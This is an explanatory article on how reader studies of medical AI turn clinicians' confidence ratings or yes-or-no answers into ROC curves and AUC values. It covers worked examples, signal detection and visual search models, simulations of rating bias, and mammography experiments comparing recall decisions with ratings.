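# Confidence scales and yes-or-no answers in evaluations of medical AI

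## How readers' answers become a ROC curve

A reader study is an experiment in which several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of medical cases, usually images such as mammograms or CT scans. Researchers compare the readers' answers with the truth about each patient, as established by a reference standard such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up or the judgment of an expert panel. Statisticians also call the design a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study. Radiologists had used it for decades to compare imaging methods before developers of medical AI adopted it.

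Some of these developers compare an AI system working alone with clinicians. PANORAMA, the subject of *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), did this for pancreatic cancer on CT, with 68 radiologists from 12 countries. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, the AI system scored 0.92 and the pooled radiologists scored 0.88. Other studies compare the same clinicians with and without AI. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, thirteen readers looked for eight kinds of abnormality, and their overall score rose from 0.689 without AI to 0.909 with it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, made both comparisons. AI alone scored 0.93, consultant radiologists 0.90 and junior residents 0.84. Using AI raised the residents'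 scores by less than 0.03, a difference that could be due to chance.

All of these scores are areas under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area, or AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect separation of diseased from healthy cases. Yes-or-no (binary) answers give only one point per reader on the graph, so researchers who want a curve for each reader ask readers to rate how confident they are that disease is present. The scale may have five steps, from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", or run from 0 to 100.

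Studies report readers' accuracy differently even when the clinical question is much the same. Clinicians report a hip fracture as present or absent, and they do the same for intussusception, a condition in which one stretch of a child's bowel slides into the next. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* gives a single pair of accuracy figures for each of three radiologists, while *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* gives a whole ROC curve for each of five clinicians.

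### Thresholds and operating points

Sensitivity, or the true positive fraction (TPF), is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. The false positive fraction (FPF) is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls positive, which equals one minus specificity.

A single pair of sensitivity and specificity values can't separate a reader's skill from their willingness to say yes. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, asks us to imagine two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality, and the other waits for stronger evidence. The first finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for biopsy. That radiologist therefore has higher sensitivity and lower specificity, even though both are equally good at telling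 cancer from healthy tissue.

In Metz's explanation, each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the radiologist. Across many cases, these degrees of suspicion form two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for healthy patients and one, further up the scale, for diseased patients. The radiologist calls a case positive when suspicion exceeds a decision threshold. In Metz's drawing, a high threshold gives a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of about 95%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of sensitivity and specificity, and the ROC curve is the line through all of these points, with sensitivity (TPF) on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity (FPF) on the horizontal. The less the two distributions overlap, the higher the curve. The overlap depends on the radiologist's skill, the image quality, and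 the balance of early and advanced disease among the cases.

The argument for collecting whole curves is that a single point from each method may not show which method is better. Suppose that readers have higher sensitivity but lower specificity with method B than with method A. B's curve may lie above A's, A's may lie above B's, or both points may lie on the same curve, in which case the methods are equally good and the readers only set their thresholds differently. The argument is strong, provided that the rest of the curve describes decisions the readers could actually make.

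### A worked example

In this example, one reader rates 50 healthy and 50 diseased cases from 1 (definitely healthy) to 5 (definitely diseased). In each row of the table, the last two columns give the operating point if that row's rating and all higher ratings count as positive.

| Rating | Healthy cases | Diseased cases | FPF | TPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
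| 3 | 7 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The calculation starts with the highest rating and adds one level at a time. If only a 5 counts as positive, the reader catches 20 of the 50 diseased cases and wrongly flags 2 of the 50 healthy ones, so TPF is 0.40 and FPF is 0.04. If a 4 counts too, the reader catches 33 and wrongly flags 6, which gives 0.66 and 0.12. Five levels yield only four useful points, because the bottom row counts every case as positive and so always catches every diseased case and flags every healthy one. The textbook chapter *Ratings Paradigm* treats such a task as four yes-or-no tasks that the reader carries out at once, each with its own threshold. This takes much less time than four separate sessions, but the reader has to keep all four thresholds steady from the first case to the last.

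The empirical ROC curve connects (0, 0), the four points and (1, 1) with straight lines. The region under each line is a trapezoid, whose area is its width multiplied by its average height. From left to right, the five areas are 0.008, 0.042, 0.104, 0.209 and 0.480. Their sum, 0.843, is the empirical AUC.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) showed that the AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases here form 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The diseased case has the higher rating in 1,953 of them, the two ratings tie in 308, and the healthy case has the higher rating in 239. So the AUC is (1,953 + 154) / 2,500, which is 0.843 again. It estimates how often the reader would pick out the diseased patient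 if shown one diseased and one healthy case together. The *Ratings Paradigm* chapter points out that clinicians never have to do this task.

The calculation uses only the order of the ratings, so relabeling them A to E, or 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, would leave every figure in the table the same. For this reason, *Ratings Paradigm* warns against averaging ratings and against assuming that one reader's 4 means the same as another's. The warning applies equally to a scale from 0 to 100, where it is more tempting to treat the answers as measurements.

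Joining a few points with straight lines usually underestimates the area under the true, smooth curve. Many analysts therefore fit a curve instead, most often assuming that readers' suspicion has one normal distribution for healthy patients and another for diseased patients. The difference in area can be small. Hanley and McNeil used one reader's five-level ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems and obtained an area of 0.893 with straight lines and 0.911 with a fitted curve. For 70 patients with a lung nodule on a chest radiograph, the review *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) gives 0.728 and 0.734.

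### The same judgments as yes or no

Suppose the reader in the example had answered only yes or no, with "yes" covering what had been a 4 or a 5. The judgments are the same, but only one operating point remains, with a TPF of 0.66 and an FPF of 0.12. Straight lines join this point to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the graph. The area under the left-hand line is ½ × 0.12 × 0.66 = 0.040, and the area under the right-hand line is 0.88 × (0.66 + 1) / 2 = 0.730. The total area is 0.77, compared with 0.843 for the five-level ratings.

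The result holds for any binary response. Under the left-hand line the area is ½ × FPF × TPF, and under the right-hand line it is ½ × (1 − FPF) × (1 + TPF). When the two are added, the products of FPF and TPF cancel:

AUC = ½ × (TPF + 1 − FPF) = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same formula by comparing pairs of cases, one diseased and one healthy. The diseased case ranks higher when the reader says yes to it and no to the healthy one, which happens with probability sensitivity × specificity. The AUC is that probability plus half the probability of a tie, which occurs when the reader gives both cases the same answer. The formula is also a rescaling of an older summary, Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example, Youden's index is 0.54, and adding one and halving gives 0.77. The "AUC" of a binary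 response therefore adds no information to the sensitivity and specificity that the researchers already had.

Muschelli also objects to the sloping lines because they suggest that the reader could work at any point along them, when the data show only one point. Without credit for ties, the area is sensitivity × specificity, which is 0.58 in the example. Muschelli tried common statistical packages on a small data set with a binary predictor. Most reported an area of 0.604, which counts ties as half, but one Stata command reported 0.364.

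The area under the two lines still depends on where the reader draws the line between yes and no, which is the problem the ROC curve was meant to solve. If the reader had said yes only to cases worth a 5, the formula would give 0.68; with a cut at 3 or above it would give 0.78, and with a cut at 2 or above, 0.71. The same reader with the same perceptions can therefore get anything between 0.68 and 0.78. An analyst may prefer to fit a smooth curve through the single point, assuming that suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. For the point at 0.12 and 0.66, this gives an area of about 0.87, which is more than the full set of ratings gave. A single point doesn't determine the area, so choosing a value requires an assumption about answers that nobody collected.

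The choice of 4 as the lowest "yes" was arbitrary as well. On a five-level scale, readers never say which ratings they would report as positive, so a 3 could mean either yes or no. *Ratings Paradigm* recommends instead asking readers whether the case is diseased, and then whether their confidence in that answer is low, medium or high. The answers form a six-level scale from a confident no to a confident yes, and the first question sets the operating point, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

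### What the extra levels contribute

The fall from 0.843 to 0.77 occurs because shrinking the scale to two levels turns 638 pairs of cases with different ratings into ties. The reader loses half a point on each of the 501 pairs in which the diseased case had the higher rating, and gains half a point on each of the 137 in which the healthy case did. The net loss is 182 points out of 2,500, or 0.073.

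Most of that loss comes from cases where the reader says no. Grading the yes cases as 4 or 5 had added only 0.011 to the area, while grading the no cases as 1, 2 or 3 had added 0.062. About 85% of the extra area therefore reflects distinctions among patients whom this reader would have reported as free of disease. Those distinctions may be real, since a patient graded 3 in the example is far more likely to have the disease than one graded 1, but a yes-or-no report would not have included them.

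Adding levels to a confidence scale does not necessarily increase the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Muschelli gives an example in which each answer on a binary scale is split into two levels with nearly the same ratio of diseased to healthy cases. The resulting four-level scale has practically the same AUC as the binary one. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives the general rule that the yes-or-no answers alone determine the middle point of the curve, and confidence moves the rest of the curve outward only as far as it helps distinguish the two classes of case.

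Whether asking for ratings helps may depend on the task. In *"Binary" and "Non-Binary" Detection Tasks*, Gur, Rockette and Bandos (2007) separate detection, which is deciding whether an abnormality is present, from interpretation (usually called characterisation), which is deciding whether it is benign or malignant. A visible nodule can look more or less malignant, and a radiologist who rates it 3 out of 5 is expressing a doubt that might well appear in a written report. A radiologist who has overlooked a nodule has no such doubt to express, and if detection is all-or-none, the ratings given to apparently clear images may have little to do with the disease. Gur and colleagues observe that most detection studies nevertheless ask for ratings.

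*Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* points out that radiologists have relied almost exclusively on ROC analysis to compare performance since 1971, although ratings suit borderline cases. In practice, what a radiologist is looking for is often obvious once seen, and the mistakes that worry radiologists are frequently oversights.

The choice between yes-or-no answers and ratings can change the result of a comparison with AI. If an AI system has an AUC of 0.84, the AUC of the reader in the example would be 0.07 lower when calculated from yes-or-no answers but equal when calculated from ratings, even though the reader judged every case the same way. The higher AUC from ratings could reflect real information about the reader, or it could be a product of the scale.

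## Theory and simulation of what a rating adds and when it distorts

Whether the extra area under the ROC curve is real depends on whether a reader's suspicion comes in degrees. If it does, a yes-or-no answer discards most of those degrees and a rating recovers some. If the reader either sees a finding or doesn't, the numbers on a 100-point scale must come from something else. Both accounts can be expressed mathematically, so researchers can calculate the ratings each would produce and compare them with real ones.

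### The case for graded evidence

Metz's account of the two radiologists applies signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for experiments on faint lights and sounds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* lists medical tests and criminal verdicts among the theory's other uses. In the theory's terms, Metz's degrees of suspicion are amounts of evidence, a reader's skill is discriminability, and a reader's willingness to say yes is response bias.

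Experimenters can get more points on the curve by asking the observer to be strict in one series of trials and lenient in the next, or by asking for a confidence rating on every trial of a single series. Egan, Schulman and Greenberg compared the curves from the two methods in 1959. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, calls ratings the more efficient method. Ratings are also more practical with radiologists, who, according to *Ratings Paradigm*, would remember cases from one session to the next and find it hard to move their threshold on request.

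Swets also tested the theory against its main rival, the threshold model, in which the observer either detects the signal or has no information and guesses. The two theories predict differently shaped curves. The difference is easiest to see on a graph with axes stretched so that normally distributed evidence gives a straight line, because threshold models then give a line that clearly bends. Swets gathered curves from many fields, most of them based on ratings. Four people rated flashes of light on a six-step scale, and others rated whether they recognized words or smells. Twelve radiologists rated brain scans from 136 patients on a five-step scale, six reading CT and six reading radionuclide scans. The lines were close to straight in every field, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and Swets knew of no observed curve that supported another shape.

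This matters for yes-or-no studies because some common measures of accuracy imply a threshold model. Swets shows that Youden's index (TPF − FPF) is one of them. Anyone who says that two operating points with the same index show equal skill assumes that a reader's index stays constant when the reader becomes stricter or more lenient. The AUC of a binary response is a rescaled Youden's index, so the same assumption applies to it.

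The assumption can fail badly on real ratings. *Ratings Paradigm* reprints one observer's five-level ratings of 60 healthy and 50 diseased cases from a 1989 clinical study. The table below treats each possible cut between levels as the observer's yes-or-no threshold. The fourth column applies the formula for binary responses, and the last column gives the area under a smooth curve through the single point from that cut, again assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

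| Ratings counted as "yes" | FPF | TPF | AUC, binary formula | AUC, smooth curve through the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 3–5 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2–5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Under a threshold model with a constant index, the four values in the fourth column would be equal, apart from chance. Under the equal-spread model, the same would be true of the last column. The values differ in both columns. An analyst with only one of these points could report an area anywhere from 0.70 to 0.93. With all four points, the analyst no longer has to assume equal spread. In the textbook's fit, the diseased cases have 1.65 times the spread of the healthy ones, and the area is 0.87. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.86.

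Memory research has the same difficulty. In many experiments, people are asked only for a yes-or-no answer about whether they have seen an item before. Brady, Wixted and colleagues (2022, *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review*) point out that different branches of the field score these answers with different formulas, which rest on conflicting assumptions about memory signals that nobody can observe directly.

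### How fine the scale should be

If evidence is graded, a finer scale should capture more of it. Wagner, Beiden and Metz (2001), in *Continuous versus categorical data for ROC analysis*, treated the effect of a coarse scale as rounding error. They simulated reader studies with continuous ratings, then grouped the ratings into five categories. For a single reader, the grouping could make the estimate of accuracy much less precise. In studies with several readers the loss could be smaller, presumably because differences among readers then account for more of the uncertainty. The number of levels therefore matters most for an individual reader's ROC curve, which developers plot beside that of an AI system.

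It is less clear that ratings are more precise than yes-or-no answers. *Assessment of Medical Imaging Systems and Computer Aids*, a tutorial review, offers a rule of thumb for the variance of an AUC estimated from N diseased and N healthy cases:

variance ≈ AUC × (1 − AUC) / (2N)

With 40 cases of each kind and an AUC of 0.80, the variance of the AUC estimate is 0.0020. An estimate of sensitivity alone, at a fixed and known specificity, would have a variance of 0.0040 if sensitivity were also 0.80. The review attributes the lower variance to the pairing of every diseased case with every healthy one. But the average of sensitivity and specificity also uses both groups, and if both are 0.80, its variance is ¼ × (0.0040 + 0.0040) = 0.0020. By this rule, ratings estimate accuracy more precisely than sensitivity alone does, but no more precisely than the average of sensitivity and specificity.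 The stronger advantage of ratings is that the AUC doesn't change when the reader's threshold does, because adding cases can't correct an error caused by a shifting threshold.

*Ratings Paradigm* argues against very fine scales and recommends six levels. It relies on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller about how many levels people can tell apart. In one of the experiments Miller reviewed, listeners heard single tones between 100 and 8,000 Hz and had to identify each by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Miller put the limit for pitch at about six levels. Wagner and colleagues support fine scales by citing people's ability to recognize hundreds of faces, but faces differ in many ways at once, whereas a confidence rating is a position on one dimension.

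The evidence here comes from research on hearing. The chapter's author found no study of how many levels radiologists can distinguish, though experience suggested that experts dislike using more than about four. One well-known chest radiologist refused to go beyond four. The author also endorses an argument that Berbaum and colleagues made in 2002: a cooperative reader with a 100-point scale may use only a handful of values, such as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and scatter the answers around them to please the experimenter. The scale would then have six levels and some added noise. The simulations by Wagner and colleagues can't settle whether real readers make finer distinctions, because they began with continuous ratings and measured what rounding removed.

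### Findings that are either seen or missed

Gur and colleagues came to doubt the use of confidence ratings for detection after noticing that readers in their own studies hardly used the middle of the scale for some findings. They divide detection into two kinds. Some abnormalities have sharp, well-defined features, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a rib fracture, a foreign body or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits in the breast. A reader who notices one usually knows at once what it is and seldom needs another image to confirm it. A mass or a faint shadow in the lung is less distinct and may be a fold of normal tissue. The reader may still be unsure after checking the surrounding area, earlier examinations, the opposite breast or a view from another angle. Gur and colleagues consider a confidence rating natural for these less distinct findings, but suspect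 that for well-defined ones it measures something else, such as how subtle the abnormality looked to a reader who had no doubt it was there.

The main evidence comes from a study in which seven readers rated four abnormalities. The table gives the share of cases rated below 11% or above 89%.

| Abnormality | Average of seven readers | Lowest reader | Highest reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 95% | 89% | 99% |
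| Rib fracture | 87% | 54% | 100% |
| Interstitial disease | 67% | 34% | 91% |
| Nodule | 64% | 29% | 86% |

The readers gave these extreme ratings even though they were asked during training to spread their answers widely. For pneumothorax, about 5 cases in 100 were rated between 11% and 89%, so a handful of patients determined much of the curve's shape. Gur and colleagues describe most of such a curve as an extrapolation from a few badly placed points.

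Nodules received the fewest extreme ratings of the four, which put them at the graded end. Yet they are the usual example of a yes-or-no task, since a radiologist reports a nodule as present or absent. A yes-or-no report therefore doesn't prove that the perception behind it was all-or-none. Readers also differed widely. Two gave extreme ratings to only about 30% of the nodule cases and three to about 80% or more, so a scale that suits one reader's way of judging nodules may not suit another's.

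Extreme ratings alone don't refute signal detection theory, because very strong evidence for pneumothorax would also make readers confident about nearly every case. But readers would then be right about nearly every case too, and Gur and colleagues report that they confidently rated diseased cases as clear more often when the abnormality was well defined. Such confident misses would be expected if readers either notice the finding or don't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a rating below 11% can still be 1 or 9, and the table doesn't show whether those small differences were related to disease.

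### How uninformative ratings lower the area

Gur and colleagues then calculated what happens if a reader's yes or no already contains everything the reader knows about the disease. Ratings then have the same distribution for diseased and healthy patients among the yes cases, and likewise among the no cases. Yes cases tend to have higher ratings than no cases, but the two sets of ratings may overlap. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen yes case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen no case.

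The result follows from comparing pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, as when calculating the AUC. There are four kinds of pair.

| Answer to diseased case | Answer to healthy case | Share of pairs | Credit from yes or no | Credit from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | TPF × (1 − FPF) | 1 | θ |
| No | Yes | (1 − TPF) × FPF | 0 | 1 − θ |
| Yes | Yes | TPF × FPF | ½ | ½ |
| No | No | (1 − TPF) × (1 − FPF) | ½ | ½ |

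The last two rows contribute the same amount to both areas. In the first row, ratings lose 1 − θ per pair, and in the second they gain 1 − θ per pair. The share of pairs in the first row minus the share in the second is TPF − FPF, so

rating AUC = binary AUC − (1 − θ) × (TPF − FPF)

A reader who does better than chance has a TPF above the FPF, so uninformative ratings can only lower the area or leave it unchanged. Since TPF − FPF equals 2 × binary AUC − 1, the loss depends only on θ and the binary AUC, and is the same for strict and lenient readers who share those two values.

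Gur and colleagues modeled the ratings in each group as normally distributed with the same standard deviation. When the group means are 2 standard deviations apart, the difference between a yes rating and a no rating has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is positive is 0.921, so 1 − θ is about 0.079. For a binary AUC of 0.80, TPF − FPF is 0.60, so the loss is 0.079 × 0.60 = 0.047.

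They also simulated 40 diseased and 40 healthy cases, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. These are the results for an FPF of 0.05 and a separation of 2 standard deviations, beside the loss that the formula gives.

| True binary AUC | Bias of ratings, formula | Bias of ratings, simulation | Variance, binary | Variance, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.031 | −0.033 | 0.00182 | 0.00369 |
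| 0.80 | −0.047 | −0.047 | 0.00172 | 0.00305 |
| 0.90 | −0.063 | −0.063 | 0.00112 | 0.00209 |

The ratings were less precise as well as biased. At an AUC of 0.80, their variance was 1.8 times that of the yes-or-no answers, so a study using ratings would need nearly twice as many cases for the same precision. The variance is higher because a pair with two yes answers, or two no answers, always scores half a point on the binary scale, while uninformative ratings give it a whole point or nothing at random. This adds chance variation without changing the average.

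Both effects weaken a comparison of two methods. Suppose a reader's true binary AUC is 0.80 with one method and 0.90 with another, and the reader tries each method on a separate set of 80 cases. When the reader gives ratings, the expected difference shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.084, and with the simulated variances it falls from 1.9 standard errors to 1.2. A real improvement from AI assistance would be harder to detect. If readers were compared with an AI system working alone, the bias would lower only the readers' scores, so an AI system no better than the readers would appear to lead by about 0.05.

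The calculation is correct, but the size of the bias depends on how many reversals it assumes. A reversal occurs when a case that the reader would call positive gets a lower rating than one the reader would call negative. The loss comes from these reversals. A lack of information within the two groups doesn't reduce the expected area, since it leaves the last two rows of the table of pairs unchanged. When Gur and colleagues moved the group means 4 standard deviations apart, reversals almost vanished, and the bias at a binary AUC of 0.80 fell below 0.001. The variance was still 1.6 times as high as with binary answers.

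Reversals cannot occur if the reader first answers yes or no and then states a confidence level, as *Ratings Paradigm* recommends, because every yes then ranks above every no. They could occur if the reader gives only a number from 0 to 100. For example, a reader might clearly see a tiny pneumothorax but enter 55 because it is tiny, then enter 60 for a cloudy image in which nothing is visible. Instructions to use the whole scale would make such answers more likely. Gur and colleagues chose the two separations for their simulation rather than estimating them from readers, so the figure of 0.047 illustrates a possible effect and shouldn't be used to correct published results.

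### How informative ratings raise the area

Now suppose that every yes case ranks above every no case, and that ratings within each group may carry information about disease. Let a_yes be the AUC calculated only from the cases that got a yes, and a_no the AUC calculated only from those that got a no. In the table of pairs, the first two rows then earn the same credit from ratings as from binary answers. The third row earns a_yes and the fourth earns a_no, where binary answers earn ½. The gain from using ratings is therefore

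TPF × FPF × (a_yes − ½) + (1 − TPF) × (1 − FPF) × (a_no − ½)

In the five-level example, with 4 and 5 counted as yes, a_yes is 0.636 and a_no is 0.707, so the two terms are the 0.011 and 0.062 already found for that reader. The second term is larger mainly because pairs with two no answers are almost four times as common as pairs with two yes answers.

The observer from the 1989 study shows the same pattern. With a cut at 4, the binary formula gives 0.815 and the full ratings give 0.861. Ranking the yes cases accounts for 0.005 of the 0.046 gain, and ranking the no cases accounts for 0.040. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from ranking patients whom the observer would have reported as healthy at that threshold.

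A different threshold changes the balance. If this observer had also said yes to the cases rated 3, about three-quarters of the gain would have come from the yes cases. This is because, under the formula, pairs with two no answers outnumber pairs with two yes answers only when specificity is higher than sensitivity. Readers who call few healthy patients positive but miss some disease therefore get most of their additional area from how they grade the cases they answered no to, unless those grades are much less informative than the grades they give to yes cases.

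Ratings can therefore test the two theories against each other. If readers either see a finding or miss it, a diseased patient whose abnormality they missed looks the same to them as a healthy patient, and a_no should be close to ½. If suspicion is graded, a_no should be higher. For the 1989 observer it is 0.63, calculated from 16 diseased and 57 healthy cases. The tutorial review's rule of thumb for groups of unequal size puts the standard error at roughly 0.07, so the value is about two standard errors above chance. This suggests that the observer had some useful suspicion about the cases called negative, but does not establish it. Researchers who have collected both a yes-or-no answer and a rating could report a_yes and a_no for each reader, to show how much of an AUC depends on distinctions that a clinical report would leave out.

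A high a_no shows that the reader could have found more of the disease by lowering the threshold, with a known increase in false alarms. The extra area is clinically useful if the threshold could realistically move, for example because a screening program decides to recall more patients. If nobody would ever act on a rating of 2 out of 5, the area that rating adds reflects an ability that never benefits patients.

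### Models that allow for missed findings

Statisticians have also built curves for readers who miss some findings completely and have graded suspicion about the rest. Dorfman and Berbaum (2001), in *Formal contaminated binormal model and fits of the model to classic ROC data*, start from the usual two normal distributions but assume that the reader picks up no sign of disease in some of the diseased cases. The evidence for those cases then has the same distribution as the evidence for healthy ones. They call the model "contaminated" because these misses are mixed in with the diseased cases that the reader did perceive.

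Let α be the share of diseased cases in which the reader picks up some sign, and μ the distance between the evidence for those cases and the evidence for healthy ones, in standard deviations. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the curve is

AUC = α × Φ(μ/√2) + (1 − α) × ½

If α is 0.7 and μ is 3, the area under the ROC curve is 0.84. The reader detects 65% of the diseased cases at an FPF of 0.05 and 75% at 0.20, by which point the reader has found nearly all the perceptible disease. Raising the FPF from 0.20 to 0.50 adds another 10 percentage points of sensitivity, but almost all of that gain comes from correct guesses on cases in which the reader saw nothing.

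If μ becomes very large, the reader is certain about every abnormality they notice. The curve becomes a straight line from the point with an FPF of 0 and a TPF of α to the upper-right corner, and the area under it is (1 + α)/2. The binary formula gives the same area for a reader with a sensitivity of α and a specificity of 1. Yes-or-no answers therefore give the same area as ratings when a finding is either clearly seen or missed and the reader never raises a false alarm.

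Dorfman and Berbaum developed the contaminated model for studies with very few false positives. If a reader makes none, every observed point lies on the left edge of the graph, and a conventional normal model, unlike the contaminated model, may fit a perfect curve even though the reader missed part of the disease. They also fitted the contaminated model to ordinary data from well-known radiology experiments, and it fitted several of them better than conventional models did. Missed findings may therefore be common even in studies whose ratings look well spread.

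This result is compatible with the straight lines that Swets found. Swets ruled out models in which all the evidence is all-or-none, but a mixture of missed and perceived cases is harder to recognize because it mainly makes the evidence for diseased patients look more spread out. If a reader misses 20% of diseased patients and the evidence for the rest lies 3 standard deviations above that for healthy patients, the diseased group as a whole has a spread of 1.56, compared with 1.65 in the fit to the 1989 observer's ratings. A curve with unequal spread could therefore come from graded evidence that varies more among diseased patients or from a reader who overlooked some of them, and ratings from about a hundred cases can hardly distinguish the two.

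*The radiological search model*, from the same textbook as *Ratings Paradigm*, describes in more detail how readers miss lesions. Chakraborty's model builds on Nodine and Kundel's account of visual search, in which a radiologist first takes in the whole image at a glance and then examines the places that stood out. The model uses three quantities: λ is the average number of suspicious but harmless places per image, ν is the chance that a given lesion stands out, and μ is how much more suspicious lesions look than harmless places once the reader examines them. The rating for the whole case is the rating of its most suspicious place.

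Some images have no suspicious place at all, and the reader then has nothing to rate. As a result, the curve stops before it reaches the upper-right corner. *ROC predictions of the RSM*, another chapter, derives the end-point. Under the model's assumptions, a healthy image contains no suspicious place with probability e^(−λ). For a diseased image with L lesions, none of the lesions and no harmless place stands out with probability e^(−λ) × (1 − ν)^L. The highest values that the reader can reach by lowering the threshold are therefore

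FPF = 1 − e^(−λ) and TPF = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 − ν)^L

For a reader with λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.7, and one lesion in each diseased patient, the curve ends at an FPF of 0.39 and a TPF of 0.82. In the other 61% of healthy patients and 18% of diseased ones, nothing attracted the reader's attention. However lenient the reader became, these cases would remain negative unless the reader called some of them positive at random. A straight line from the end of the curve to the top-right corner represents that guessing, and the area under it counts toward the AUC.

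The chapter's example has a much less selective reader, with an average of two harmless suspicious places per image. Lowering the threshold first raises this reader's FPF from 0.27 to 0.63, but later steps of the same size barely raise it, and the points crowd together near 0.86. In conventional models, by contrast, the reader can reach every point on the curve, because every image arouses at least a little suspicion. It matters which description is right when readers use a 0–100 scale, because they must give a number for every case, including those in which nothing stood out. In the CT colonography study that Mallett and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, many such numbers were zeros.

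The search model also separates two skills that a single AUC combines. A reader can miss a lesion by failing to notice it, or by noticing it and dismissing it. *Search and classification performances*, another chapter, measures search by how far the curve's end-point lies from the diagonal line of guessing. A reader who never marks anything avoids every false alarm but finds no lesions, and so scores zero for search. Ratings can show how well a reader judges the places that stood out, but extra levels on the scale can't recover a lesion that the reader never noticed. *ROC predictions of the RSM* adds that the area falls when a reader reports only the more suspicious places, even if the reader's perception is unchanged. Under this model, the AUC depends partly on the reader's threshold, although independence from the threshold was the main reason for preferring it to a single operating point.

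The choice among these models may make little practical difference to the total area under the curve (AUC). Chakraborty and Svahn (2011), in *Estimating the parameters of a model of visual search from ROC data*, fitted the search model and a standard smooth curve to the same data from five readers, who had each used two imaging methods. The average areas differed by less than 1%, so a comparison of AUCs would have come out much the same with either model. But the curves had different shapes, so a claim about the sensitivity these readers would reach at some other specificity would have depended more on the model. This is especially true toward the right of the graph, where the standard curve represents increasingly lenient decisions and the search model represents guesses.

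## Experiments in which the same readers gave both kinds of answer

Researchers can test these models by asking the same readers for both a rating and a yes-or-no answer. If a reader bases both answers on the same evidence, saying yes is equivalent to giving a rating above some threshold. The operating point for the reader's yes-or-no answers should then lie on the ROC curve from their ratings, apart from random variation.

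The five-level example shows how to measure the vertical distance between a yes-or-no point and the rating curve. That reader's ratings gave a TPF of 0.66 at an FPF of 0.12. Suppose the reader went through the cases again, answering only yes or no, and reached a TPF of 0.72 at the same FPF. The yes-or-no point would lie 0.06 above the rating curve, so the reader would have done better without the scale. If the reader had only become stricter or more lenient, the point would have moved along the curve, and the vertical distance would be zero.

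### Recall decisions compared with ratings

In *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) measured this distance for nine experienced radiologists. Each radiologist read 155 screening mammograms, a set with more cancers than ordinary screening would contain. For each woman, they decided whether to recall her for further tests and gave a rating from 0 to 100.

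Of the nine radiologists, four did better with the ratings, four did better with the recall decision, and one had a binary point exactly on the rating curve. The distances from the curve ranged from 0.046 in one direction to 0.128 in the other. The mean was 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.063), so these readers showed no general tendency to do better with either kind of answer.

The results for individual readers are much less certain. Their confidence intervals averaged 0.2 in width, or about 0.1 on either side of the estimate. If a reader's recall decisions had a sensitivity of 0.80 and the estimated distance was zero, the rating curve could still pass anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90 at that specificity. This rules out a gross mismatch, but not a difference of 0.05 or even nearly 0.10. The study had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 in any one reader.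 Only one of the nine readers had a statistically significant distance, and nine tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time.

The nine radiologists' average distance is precise enough to test for the bias simulated in the group's earlier paper, *"Binary" and "Non-Binary" Detection Tasks*. Take a reader with an FPF of 0.25 and a TPF of 0.83, whose ratings for yes and no cases have means 2 standard deviations apart, as in the simulation's more pessimistic version. At the same FPF, that reader's rating curve would reach a TPF of only 0.63, which is 0.20 below the binary point. The radiologists' average distance is far too small to fit that prediction. With means 4 standard deviations apart, the predicted distance is only 0.03, which the data allow. Readers deciding on recall from mammograms therefore seem to rank their yes cases above their no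 cases most of the time. These data don't show whether the same is true for pneumothorax or rib fracture, the findings for which Gur and colleagues most doubted the value of ratings.

The test also checks the rating curve only at the reader's own decision threshold. Every other point on the curve is a virtual operating point, a threshold the reader never used for a decision. A binary point can lie exactly on the curve even if the ratings for the cases the reader answered "no" are pure noise, because shuffling those ratings changes the curve only to the right of the point.

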